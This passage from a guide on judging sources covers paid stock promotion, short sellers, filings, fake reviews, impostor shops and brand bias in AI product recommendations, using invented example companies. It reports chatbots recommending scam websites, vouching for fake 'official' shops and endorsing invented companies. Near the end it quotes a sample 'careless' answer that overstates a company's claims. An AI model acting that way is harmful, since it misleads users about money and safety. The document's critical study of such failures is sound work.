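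The researchers compared the paid articles with 334 others by the same writers that showed no sign of payment. In the three days after publication, trading volume rose over 50% more for the paid articles. Among companies as small as the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, the share price rose an average of 8% over six months, then lost the whole gain within a year and eventually stood 2.5% below where it had started. Large companies' prices didn't move.

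Small companies were also more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the paid articles. An assistant that found all three in one week could think they corroborate each other, but they may be parts of one campaign. The overlap also makes it harder to tell how much of the price rise came from the article, though Kogan and colleagues tried to control for it.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* seems to contradict these results. It also studied paid articles on Seeking Alpha, from promotion schemes that the SEC took action against in April 2017, but found that share prices reacted less and trading volume rose less after these articles than after legitimate ones. The paper concludes that the market appears to price fake news correctly.

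The findings on prices may be compatible, because a reaction can be smaller than the reaction to real news and still be too large for an article with no real news. The 8% rise also took six months and occurred only among the smallest companies, so a study of trading around the publication date, averaged over companies of all sizes, could easily miss it. The findings on volume conflict more directly, most likely because the studies used different comparisons. Kogan and colleagues used other articles by the same twenty writers, who may not have had much of a following when they weren't promoting something. A broader sample of legitimate articles would include some with important news.

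Both papers found that readers couldn't recognise the paid articles. In Kogan and colleagues' study, commenters used the words "fake" and "fraud" no more often under paid articles than under others. The other paper also found that Seeking Alpha's editors were only modestly able to detect them.

Software did better, but by how much depended on the program. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* reports that machine learning could identify paid articles from their language. Kogan and colleagues used a ready-made program that counts types of words and gives a text an authenticity score from 0 to 100. Liars tend to use "I" less often, write shorter sentences and give fewer details of time and place. The paid articles scored 19 on average and the others 33, but the two groups overlapped a lot. With a strict threshold, the program flagged 17 of the 171 paid articles and one of the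 334 others.

The program is about 33 times as likely to flag a paid article as an unpaid one, though that figure is shaky because a second false alarm would have halved it. If promoters had secretly paid for 3% of the articles on a site, a flag would raise the probability that an article was paid for from 3% to about 50%. Without a flag, the probability would still be 2.7%, because the program misses nine paid articles in ten. An assistant can use suspicious wording as a reason to look harder, but it shouldn't treat ordinary wording as reassurance. The articles tested also date from before language models, which promoters can now use to add as many first-person anecdotes as they want.

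Exposure of the scheme also hurt honest companies. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, found that small investors then traded less on all news from these platforms, including legitimate news. For small firms, trading volume fell by 23.5%. In the earlier version of the study, the response to newspapers, press releases and company filings didn't change, so investors had apparently become wary of the platforms in particular. An assistant that blacklisted Seeking Alpha would make the same mistake and lose a lot of honest work on companies that few others write about.

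### Paid research that holds up

Some of the research that companies pay for is much better than this. Accounting Today's *Research Compares Paid-for Stock Analysts with Auditors* describes a study by three accounting professors, Bruce Billings, William Buslepp and Ryan Huston. They matched 247 paid-for reports with the same number of brokers' reports on companies of similar size, age and volatility, then compared the forecasts with what the companies later earned. They found no significant difference in bias or accuracy, although Buslepp had expected the paid-for research to be "garbage". The paid analysts may have been slightly more accurate when forecasting two years ahead, and the shares they recommended beat the market over the following year.

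Brokers are a weak benchmark because their employers often want business from the companies they cover. But the professors also compared the paid analysts' forecasts with actual earnings and found no significant optimism, which is stronger evidence. With 247 pairs, they could have missed a small bias.

The professors studied only firms with a reasonable claim to independence and excluded *investor-relations reports*, which are marketing presented as research. Proper paid research differs in its contract terms. The client can't block an unfavourable report or cancel the contract early, and it often pays a lump sum in cash at the start. The client can correct factual errors in a draft, but the analyst removes the forecasts and the recommendation before sending it. Some research firms also forbid their analysts to own or trade the client's shares.

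These terms matter because the analyst earns much the same whether or not the report is favourable. An analyst whom the company pays in shares, or can dismiss after one unfavourable report, has a strong reason to flatter it. Halden Ridge's paid newsletter has none of these protections, and its publisher presumably wants another contract.

The EU has now turned most of these terms into rules. *The EU code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in May, covers analysts' reports that the company concerned has paid for wholly or partly. It took effect on 7 September 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

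| Pressure on the analyst | Rule in the EU code |
|---|---|
| The company cancels after a bad report | The first contract lasts at least two years and each renewal at least one; the company can't end it early over the content |
| The company withholds payment until it likes the result | It pays at least half of the annual fee soon after signing and on each anniversary |
| The company offers a bonus for optimism | No part of the pay may depend on the content |
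| The company edits the verdict | It may not check a draft that contains a recommendation or target price |
| The analyst owns the shares | Analysts may not trade them, with narrow exceptions |
| The research firm depends on one client | It discloses the client's share of its revenue if this is above 5% |

A contract can still end early for objective reasons, such as the company leaving the stock exchange or repeatedly failing to pay. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Commission itself added the explicit ban on ending a contract because the company dislikes the research. The remaining weak point is renewal, because an analyst near the end of a two-year contract knows that the company can let it lapse without giving a reason.

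A report that follows the code must carry the words "issuer-sponsored research" on every page. It must also include a short summary that states whether the company paid all or part of the cost and describes any other business between the company and the research provider in the past year. An assistant can learn far more from these disclosures than from an ordinary disclaimer. If the research stops meeting the code's requirements, the provider must relabel updates as a "marketing communication".

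An assistant should therefore give more weight to a forecast in a report with the EU label than to one in a paid newsletter, while telling the user that the company paid for both. It shouldn't give extra weight to figures that the analyst copied from the company, such as Halden Ridge's 91% recovery rate.

It is too early to know whether the code works. The Commission modelled it on a 2022 French charter that AMAFI, a French financial trade association, helped to write. AMAFI's *Sponsored research* credits the charter with nearly 340 contracts in effect at the end of 2025 and with making companies more visible to investors, but greater visibility does not mean that forecasts are more accurate. The code will probably increase the amount of paid research that assistants read, because a company that pays the full cost must make the report free to the public.

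American providers don't have to follow an equivalent code. A speaker at the forum IR Magazine covered suggested asking whether they comply with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's rule 2241 on analysts' conflicts of interest. The rule binds investment banks but not every provider of company-sponsored research. For an American report, the assistant has to look for the contract terms in the disclosures at the end, and should assume little protection if it can't find them.

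### Reading a payment notice

The main American rule on paid promotion is section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933. It prohibits publicising a security in return for payment from the issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. Payment in shares counts, and so does money the promoter expects to receive later.

An assistant should check the notice for who paid, how much, in what form and for what period. A newsletter paid in shares, for instance, gains from every rise in the price until it sells them. Writers who own the shares but were not paid for the article are allowed to praise them on sites like Seeking Alpha as long as they disclose the holding.

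The law's list of payers doesn't mention ordinary shareholders or hedge funds. A notice may also name an unknown marketing firm, and the SEC warns investors that the firm's money may come from a company insider. An accurate disclosure can still leave out the important part. In July 2026 an investment adviser settled an SEC case about offering documents that disclosed fees to the managers of a property investment, but not that the adviser would receive a share of them. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) notes that the clients generally made money, but that this didn't excuse the adviser.

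An article with no payment notice may still have been paid for, even on a site that bans paid articles. Seeking Alpha announced in June 2012 that it would stop publishing them, but the Biozone article appeared there fifteen months later.

### Short sellers

Short sellers sometimes bet against small companies by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Activist short sellers also publish reports explaining why the price should fall. These reports can be valuable, because a short seller might spend months looking for bad news that nobody else has a motive to publish.

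The SEC warns that false rumours can be negative as well as positive, since a fraudster can drive a share price down and then buy cheaply. A short seller profits when the price falls, so an assistant that discounts Halden Ridge's press releases as self-interested has the same reason not to accept a short seller's report as independent criticism.

The best-known recent case is that of Andrew Left, a frequent guest on business television who published as Citron Research. In July 2024 the SEC sued him and his firm over at least 26 recommendations concerning 23 companies. Share prices moved by more than 12% on average after these recommendations, and according to the complaint Left quickly traded against his own advice. For instance, he told followers that he would hold one company's stock until it reached $65, but began selling at $28. The SEC also alleged that Citron called itself independent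 and denied taking money from third parties, although it had arrangements with hedge funds.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted Left on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four, each concerning trades in a particular company. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California reported in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* that he made at least $21 million from the scheme. He promoted companies as well as attacking them. In November 2018, when Nvidia shares stood at about $144, he announced that Citron was buying them and expected the price to reach $165 before $120. Within two hours he sold everything he had bought before the announcement for about $150 a share, making at least $960,000.

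The case may not be over. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that Left had asked for a mistrial because jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form, which included a charge that was not part of the trial. In late August, with sentencing set for the 31st, he still intended to appeal.

The conviction doesn't mean Left's criticisms were false. The law firm Fenwick points out that the government's case did not depend on his reports being untrue, and that some of the companies he attacked later faced regulators over fraud. An assistant should therefore separate a short seller's evidence from the recommendation. Photographs of an idle factory, a court record or a customer's denial of signing a contract can be checked, whoever found them. A target price deserves very little weight if the person who sets it plans to close the position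 the same day at a very different price.

Short sellers' disclaimers have become more explicit since Andrew Left's indictment. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026) reports that Muddy Waters used to disclose that it intended to close "a substantial majority" of its position after publishing, and has now added "possibly all". Left's disclaimer said that he "may" trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that "may" was misleading because he already knew that he would. Carson Block of Muddy Waters thinks the judge's jury instructions were wrong on this point, because they applied a rule about companies' registration statements to someone who had never filed one. Whoever is right about the law, an assistant can assume that the publisher of a short report may close its position the same day.

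Some promoters recommend a share while secretly selling it, which is known as *scalping*. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* describes a trader whom a New York court found liable for a $2.5 million scalping fraud.

An assistant shouldn't treat the lack of a short seller's report as a sign that a company is sound. Short sellers need shares they can borrow and a market big enough to trade in, and many of the smallest companies have neither.

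### The order of checking

The assistant should read the most reliable documents first, because they contain figures for checking everything else. For a small listed company, it should start with the audited accounts, then read records of share issues, insiders' dealings, changes of auditor and trading suspensions, and leave press releases and paid research until last. The details below are American, but most stock markets require similar documents.

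The annual report contains accounts that an outside auditor has examined. The assistant looks for revenue, cash, debts and any statement by the auditor that the company may not survive another year. Revenue is especially useful for checking Halden Ridge, whose chief executive claims that "we are commercial today". If the mine waste contains 0.3% nickel and nickel sells for $15,000 a tonne, a plant that treated 2,000 tonnes a day and recovered 91% of the metal would produce about 5.5 tonnes of nickel a day, worth roughly $30 million a year. A 30-day run at 20 tonnes a day would produce 1.6 tonnes, worth about $25,000. If the accounts show $25,000 from nickel sales, the assistant has a third reason, based on audited figures, to believe that the plant is small.

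Low revenue and doubts about survival are common among honest companies that are still developing a product. They show that Halden Ridge isn't commercial yet and will need more money, but not that its process fails.

A company without revenue usually raises money by selling new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. If Halden Ridge has 100 million shares and issues another 25 million, somebody who owned 1% now owns 0.8%. The assistant should compare the dates of these sales with those of the promotion. If the company sold shares in the same three months as the newsletter's campaign, it had an immediate reason to want a higher share price.

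Directors and senior managers of most companies that report to the SEC must disclose their trades within two business days. Sales are only moderate evidence, because managers also sell to pay taxes or buy houses. A large purchase with the manager's own money probably deserves more weight. Sellers can also hide their identity from these filings. The SEC alleges that twelve defendants hid their control of Enzolytics, a penny-stock company, and of its shares, then sold shares to the public and made about $92 million. According to the complaint, the chief executive's daughter, then a college student, received a contract to do biology-related analysis in return for 462 million shares. Morrison Foerster reports that father and daughter settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, the first of the twelve to do so. An assistant can check the notes to the accounts for large grants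 of shares in return for vaguely described services.

**Changes of auditor.** A company that reports to the SEC must announce when its auditor leaves, disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether the announcement is correct. The letter is worth finding because it is one of the few documents in the company's file that the company didn't write. Small companies often change auditors to save money, so one change is little cause for concern if the old auditor confirms the announcement. Three changes in four years, or an old auditor who disputes the announcement, would be a stronger sign of trouble.

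**Trading suspensions.** The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days, and it publishes a list of suspensions. They are rare enough to be a serious warning, but the assistant should read the reason, since the SEC also suspends trading when a company has merely stopped filing reports. The assistant should also search for the company's former names. The SEC treats frequent changes of name or business as a warning sign in themselves, and also heavier promotion of the shares than of the company's products.

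**Press releases and paid research.** By this stage the assistant knows what the company owns, earns and owes, so it can check the promotion for anything new. A release that announces a contract is more useful if it names the buyer, whose own filings may mention the deal. If the paid newsletter calls Halden Ridge cheap without counting the 25 million new shares, the assistant should recalculate the valuation with them included.

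Companies can also put promotion inside their regulatory filings, so an assistant has to know which part of a filing it is quoting.

| Part of the record | Who is answerable for it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts and their notes | The company and its officers; an auditor has examined them | The firmest figures available |
| Quarterly accounts | The company and its officers; an auditor has reviewed them less thoroughly | Fairly firm, but open to revision |
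| Specific facts in the description of the business | The company and its officers; the auditor's opinion doesn't cover them | Moderate discount |
| Praise, such as "a leading innovator" | In practice nobody, because courts usually find it too vague to mislead an investor | Promotion |
| Forecasts | The company, though US law often shields forecasts that carry proper warnings from private lawsuits | Large discount |
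| A press release attached to a filing | The company, usually under lighter rules than the filing itself | Same as any other press release |

The chief executive and finance director personally certify the annual and quarterly reports, including the parts that no auditor has checked, so a company can get into trouble over numbers outside its accounts. One case the SEC settled in July 2026 concerned operating figures that an electric-vehicle manufacturer had presented while raising $112.5 million. Companies can also be liable for opinions. Under the Supreme Court's Omnicare decision, an opinion in a registration statement may be misleading if the company leaves out important facts it knows that undermine the opinion. Vague optimism with no factual claim is much less useful to the reader, because the company risks much less by writing it.

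The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. When an American company has important news, it reports it on a Form 8-K and often attaches its press release, including promotional words like "revolutionary" and "game-changing". The release then appears on the SEC's website, where an assistant may cite it as a regulatory filing. The anti-fraud laws apply to it, as they do to any press release, but a company can usually submit it in a way that avoids some of the liability attached to a formal filing. The small companies that timed their 8-K filings to coincide with paid articles may have done so because a release looks more credible on the SEC's website.

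Some companies whose shares trade over the counter don't report to the SEC and may publish unaudited accounts. Such a company can still be honest, since an audit is expensive for a business with ten employees. But the assistant has no reliable figures to start from, and a long list of favourable articles doesn't replace them.

Enforcement will correct some of the record, but slowly. In July 2026 the SEC created a Retail Fraud Working Group, whose targets include pump-and-dump schemes and market manipulation. The agency filed its Enzolytics complaint in September 2024 and reached the first two settlements nearly two years later, over share sales from 2021 and 2022. Anyone who asked an assistant about Enzolytics during those sales would have had to rely on the filings and the pattern of share issues, because the SEC's allegations weren't yet public.

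## Checking niche products and little-known organisations

Tarnwell is not publicly traded, so it publishes no audited annual report and nobody discloses when its directors buy or sell shares. To check the water-testing kit, an assistant has to use records that other people keep for their own reasons, such as a safety regulator's recall notices or a forum where well owners compare equipment. Each source covers only a small part of the user's question.

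### Where to look first for a product

An assistant should check records of harm first, because missing a recall can lead to injury, while missing a bad review usually just wastes money. Assistants do get this wrong. According to *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, chatbots recommended poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items to CHOICE, the Australian consumer group that published it.

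In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes recalls and unverified accident reports from the public. The EU's equivalent for recalls is Safety Gate. The assistant should search for the model number and the importer as well as the brand, because shops may sell the same item under several names.

A recall is strong evidence about the model and batch it covers. A clean safety record is much weaker evidence when few people own the product. If one Tarnwell kit in 500 had a dangerous fault and the company had sold 300, there would be a 55% chance that no customer had received a faulty one. Even a customer who did receive one might never know to report it, because a kit that fails to detect lead causes no visible accident.

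Measurements by testers who bought the item as ordinary customers come next, because a maker that supplies a sample can pick a good one. Buying the item also exposes frauds that reading would not. In *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, the British consumer group Which? describes ordering from online boutiques that used AI to promote themselves. Everything came from China, and nothing matched its pictures or description.

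A test covers only a few units, and the maker may have changed the product since. Nobody has tested most niche products. The assistant may still find a partial substitute, such as a health department's comparison of several kits, or a hobbyist's post showing the kit's readings beside a certified laboratory's.

An assistant can learn from complaints what goes wrong and how the company responds, but it can't tell how often things go wrong without some idea of sales. Thirty refunds would be alarming if Tarnwell had sold 300 kits and trivial if it had sold 30,000. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, complains in *GEO Experiment* that assistants found the only bad review it had received in 24 years and treated it as a trend. The agency has an obvious interest and generalises from its own case, but it is right that one bad review in 24 years isn't a trend.

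Forum posts by long-term owners can cover things laboratories rarely measure, such as whether the reagents still work after two years in a damp shed. Somebody who has spent six years discussing pumps and filters on the same forum is probably a real well owner, because faking that history would take a lot of effort. Owners who post aren't typical, though, and some forums belong to a seller.

The assistant reads the vendor's pages last, when it already knows which of their statements need checking.

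### Customer reviews

Assistants cite review sites most when people are close to buying. Seer Interactive's *THE SIGNAL* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 answers and found that review sites received 3% of citations when users were first looking around and 23.5% as they neared a decision. Seer did the research with Trustpilot, a review site that benefits from this finding.

Some sellers improve their ratings without faking reviews, by asking only customers who seem happy to write one or by offering an unhappy customer a refund for deleting a complaint. Others do fake reviews. Research for the UK government in 2023 estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on shopping sites were probably fake. The share may be higher now, because that estimate dates from before most sellers had a language model to write reviews.

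For a niche product, the average rate of fake reviews matters less than how few fakes it takes to change the rating. If a dozen genuine reviews of Tarnwell's kit average 4.0 stars, six invented five-star reviews raise the average to 4.3. The same six would raise a 4.0 average across 2,000 reviews by about 0.003 stars.

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI. It also bans payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and company-run review sites presented as independent. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and the agency sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. But a company may still offer every customer a gift card for a review of any kind, which probably makes the reviews more favourable.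 The rule is also hard to enforce against a seller abroad who can open a new shop under another name.

An assistant should therefore read reviews for their details and give little weight to the average rating. A customer who reports that the strip turned brown in iron-rich water has given the assistant a claim to check elsewhere, whether or not the customer liked the kit. The assistant has reason to discount reviews that fit a suspicious pattern, such as nine five-star reviews posted in one weekend. Such patterns don't prove that Tarnwell wrote the reviews, and a rival can plant one-star reviews just as easily.

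### Registers, accounts and partners

For organisations, the closest equivalent to a stock-exchange filing is a public register. Its contents vary by country and type of organisation.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | The organisation's legal existence, age, directors and address | Whether it does what it advertises |
| Charity register and accounts | Income, spending and trustees | Whether the spending helped anybody |
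| Court records | Judgments and insolvencies | Disputes that ended in a private settlement |
| Regulators' lists | Permission to practise, and sanctions | The quality of the service |
| A named partner's own statement | That the partnership exists | How well it works |

Suppose a user is thinking of giving money to the Lanthorn Trust, a charity invented for this example. The trust claims on its website that it fitted 4,000 children with hearing aids last year, in partnership with a teaching hospital. Its accounts show total spending of £90,000 for the year, or £22.50 per child. That is far too little to buy hearing aids. Somebody may have donated them, but then the gift should appear in the notes to the accounts. If it doesn't, the assistant has good reason to doubt the 4,000 figure.

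If a trust says it has a partnership with a hospital, the hospital's logo on the trust's website doesn't confirm it, because anyone can copy a logo. A page about the partnership on the hospital's website would confirm it, and might also show that it was limited to one clinic day in 2023.

Organisations write most of their own register entries. For most of its history, the UK's Companies House accepted names and addresses with little checking, and it began requiring directors to verify their identity only in November 2025. Small British companies usually file unaudited accounts, often little more than a balance sheet, and most private American companies publish no accounts at all. These records are less detailed than Halden Ridge's, but filing false ones is an offence, so they deserve more weight than an About page.

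A court claim is only an allegation until a judge rules on it. A missing licence counts heavily against a clinic that needs one to treat patients, but it doesn't matter for a trade association that has no need of one. The assistant also has to check that a licence belongs to the organisation it is researching, because fraudsters sometimes use the name and registration number of a real firm.

### Impostors

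When a brand publishes little about itself, others can more easily publish under its name. In September 2026 the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky shop, 57% recommended buying there, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user against it.

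Assistants gave risky links most often for small brands and about half as often for well-known ones, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. The rate of risky links was 16% for questions about regional shops and international delivery, and assistants sometimes named regional sites for brands that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods sold there were authentic.

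These regional questions are a small data void. Companies rarely publish a page saying they have no German website, so the only pages matching a search for one may be fakes. Cheap software makes these fakes easy to make. McCarty Carino (2026) reports that the security firm Netcraft had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands.

A closure can create the same gap. Scammers copied Russell & Bromley's website after the British shoe seller stopped being an independent retailer, according to Android Authority, and cloned shops like these began to appear in ChatGPT's shopping results.

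Podqi sells protection against this problem, and it defines "risky" broadly, including abandoned web addresses that a scammer might later buy. It also counts an answer as risky even if the assistant told the user to avoid the site. Across all 6,795 answers, 9% contained a risky shop and about 5% recommended one. The rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of the test, both in September. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Netcraft counted only sites under an attacker's control, and its questions were about logging in to accounts rather than shopping.

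A subject's own writing is the best protection against impostors. Tarnwell knows best which website is its own, so a page listing its official addresses and stockists would be more useful for this purpose than any review. An assistant can confirm the website's address from the packaging, a company filing or a named partner's website. If it avoided self-written text altogether, it could be left with only pages written by impostors.

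### The advantage of a familiar name

An assistant that recommended only well-known brands would avoid most of these traps, but it would also reject real companies in their first month of trading. Some assistants already tend to do this. When Makosiewicz invented a paperweight company, Gemini and Google's AI Mode often correctly refused to treat it as real because they couldn't find it in their search results or training data.

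ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a similar test by the marketing agency Fractl, which placed an invented company beside five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in at least 94% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out, explaining that it couldn't verify the company. The article doesn't mention a comparison with a real company that had equally little coverage, so readers can't tell whether the model checked carefully or just leaves out unfamiliar names.

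Several studies have measured how much a familiar name helps. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to 80 Italian shopping questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search and a description of the buyer. They measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for it on Google. The most popular fifth of the 1,176 brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Web search did not change this pattern in mentions.

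That doesn't prove the assistants were unfair, since popular brands may be better. To separate the name from the product, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, 0.44 places lower. When the page carried another real brand's name, more popular brands had no significant advantage over less popular ones. The models seem to rank a page lower when they don't recognise the name at all, which would put Tarnwell at a disadvantage. But they had no web search in this experiment, so they couldn't check whether the unfamiliar brand existed.

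The audit also leaves out brands that no assistant mentioned at least five times. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* by choosing 533 brands in advance. They then looked for those brands in about 37,000 runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

| Type of brand | Found in a typical relevant search | Never found in any run |
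|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 0% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 0% |
| Mid-market | 23% | 12% |
| Specialists | 8% | 48% |
| Regional companies | 3% | 52% |

The four work at a company called Unusual and present their results as advice to marketers. They also treated a search as relevant if it concerned the brand's industry, so a French accounting firm could count as missing from an answer that had no reason to include it. Still, half of the specialists never appeared anywhere, and an assistant can't fairly judge a product it never finds.

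Two other results are more consistent with popularity bias than they first seem. In Fractl's second study, 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. But if an industry has a hundred brands, the top five would be 5% of the brands and get 15% of the recommendations. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for brands in five product categories and found little sign of popularity bias when they measured popularity with a commercial score of how readily consumers think of a brand. When they tried other measures, the best predictor of a high ranking was how often people searched for the brand on Google, which is how Monaco and colleagues had defined popularity. The two studies therefore differ more in how they define popularity than in how they found the models to behave.

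Both studies found that describing the buyer helps. When Malthouse and colleagues asked only for a cordless drill, Craftsman drills never appeared, but they appeared in 35% of answers to 20 questions that each described a buyer and what the drill was for. In the Italian audit, adding a buyer's circumstances also slightly weakened the bias. An assistant that asks what the user needs before recommending anything may therefore give small makers a better chance.

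### A tie-breaker that decides everything

Chu and Hou (2026) showed in *Incumbent Advantage* how a small preference can keep every newcomer from being recommended. They gave three models ten skincare products with the same price, ingredients and rating, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

The preference was still weak. When the models chose between two products, they picked an invented brand half the time if its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower. Across a larger set of trials, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and review counts explained 82.4%. Chu and Hou take the small size of these advantages as evidence against a general penalty on unknown names. It also fits a small penalty, like the one in the Italian experiment, that matters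 only when products are otherwise equal.

A slight preference for a familiar brand is defensible, since a long record is some evidence of quality. But when a user asks for one product, even a slight preference makes the assistant choose the familiar brand in every tie.

An assistant that marks down unfamiliar names and doesn't check claims also rewards dishonest newcomers over honest ones. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the unknown brand won 73% of the time when it made an invented claim about dermatologists and a clinical trial. Fake reviews could have the same effect. If a product has a dozen reviews averaging 4.00 stars, one invented five-star review raises the average to 4.08, which is more than the extra 0.075 stars a newcomer needed. The experiment's products had 5,000 reviews each, and a model might give less weight to an average of thirteen. But a small maker that refuses to cheat has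 few other ways to get past such an assistant.

### An honest maker with no press

Dunmarrow, another invented company, is three people in a workshop who build wood-burning stoves for canal boats. No newspaper or magazine has written about it. A boat owner asks an assistant whether Dunmarrow really makes its stoves or puts its name on cheap imports. Suppose half of the unknown sellers with websites like Dunmarrow's are real makers, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.50 that Dunmarrow is one.

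| What the assistant finds | Chance if Dunmarrow is a maker | Chance if it is a reseller | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is a maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No press coverage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Nine years of accounts that list workshop equipment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.79 |
| A testing laboratory confirms that it certified this model for Dunmarrow | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Two long-standing forum members describe repairs by Dunmarrow after several winters | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.99 |

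An assistant that insisted on press coverage would stop at the first row and learn almost nothing. The other three findings don't depend on press coverage, and they raise the belief from 0.49 to 0.99. The probabilities are guesses, but the belief would still reach 0.94 if all three ratios were halved.

The laboratory's answer counts the most because the laboratory has its own reputation to protect and Dunmarrow can't edit the laboratory's records. If the laboratory declined to reply, that would count only mildly against Dunmarrow, since many laboratories don't discuss their clients. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.53, and the belief after all four rows would be 0.86. A reply that the certificate number belonged to another company's stove would count much more heavily against Dunmarrow.

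All three findings could be misleading if a reseller had bought the name of a real workshop that closed, so the assistant should check that the latest accounts are recent and that the directors haven't suddenly changed. It also shouldn't conclude that Dunmarrow is a good maker just because it is a real one. A certificate shows only that a sample of the stove passed a particular test.

### What missing coverage should count for

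The 0.97 in the first row is weak evidence because reporters rarely cover three people building boat stoves, whether they are honest or not. As with Halden Ridge's missing permit, a gap in the record is stronger evidence when the claim is bigger. Suppose Dunmarrow advertised that it had sold 10,000 stoves. If that were true, some would have appeared in second-hand listings, and owners would have asked each other about spare parts. If the chance of finding no such trace is 0.02 when the claim is true and 0.50 when it is false, finding none lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.04.

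Tom's Guide treats it as a warning sign if an online shop has supposedly traded for years but has almost no presence outside its own website. The warning doesn't apply to a new shop that openly says it is new.

If nobody would have written about the subject anyway, the assistant should treat the lack of coverage as uncertainty and leave its estimate roughly where it was. How much that uncertainty matters depends on the purchase. A buyer might reasonably take a chance on a £20 stove fan from an unknown maker, but a stove in a cabin where people sleep can kill them with carbon monoxide, so the buyer should wait for the laboratory's answer before lighting it.

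## What to tell the user

A boat owner will wait for the laboratory's answer about a Dunmarrow stove only if the assistant mentions that the answer hasn't arrived. For the same reason, the assistant has to tell the user whatever else it works out about who wrote and paid for its sources. It should do this in a *provenance statement*, a sentence or two within its answer. Assistants often leave out such warnings. In Podqi's shopping test, only 9% of the answers that included a risky shop warned the user against it.

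A full statement has four parts. Suppose a family with a baby asks whether Tarnwell's kit can show that their well water is safe.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who made the claim | "Tarnwell says its kit detects lead with 99% accuracy." |
| Independent support | "I found no test of the kit by anybody else." |
| Effect on the assistant's confidence | "I wouldn't rely on a clear result to decide that a baby can drink the water." |
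| A check that would settle it | "A certified laboratory can measure the lead in a sample from your well." |

The laboratory check would show whether the family's own water contains lead, which is what they need to know. It wouldn't show whether the 99% figure is right. Testing that would take many samples with known amounts of lead.

The statement belongs next to the claim. A line at the foot of the answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", applies equally to the kit's price and its accuracy, so the user can't tell which to doubt. General notices may also have little effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed some participants Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including its pros and cons. On average, the explanation didn't change how much people trusted the answers or how willing they were to share them. It was partly reassuring, though, so a blunter notice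 might do more.

### Two answers about Halden Ridge

The user who is thinking of buying Halden Ridge shares asked whether the company's process works at commercial scale. A careless assistant could write:

> Yes. According to multiple sources, Halden Ridge's process recovers 91% of the nickel at commercial scale, and analysts consider the shares cheap. Small companies can be risky, so I'd suggest doing your own research.

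A better answer would be:

> The process probably isn't commercial yet. Halden Ridge's press releases say it is, but its annual filing describes a demonstration plant that treats 20 tonnes of waste a day, and a local reporter's count of lorries fits the filing. The 91% figure comes from the company's own 30-day run, and I found no independent test of it. A full-size plant could easily do worse, so I wouldn't buy the shares on the assumption that it will work. The most useful thing to ask for is an independent engineer's report on a longer run with ordinary waste from the site.

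The first answer cites "multiple sources", but the eighteen pages that agree all trace back to the company. The second answer names the company and distinguishes its filing from its press releases, because the filing deserves more weight. It also leaves out the "analysts", who write for a newsletter that Halden Ridge paid $30,000. If the user has read the newsletter and asks about it, the assistant should mention the payment.

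The answer changes from "Yes" to "Probably not yet" because the filing and the reporter both describe a small plant. An assistant that kept "Yes" and added "according to the company" would attribute the claim correctly but still leave the user with the wrong conclusion.

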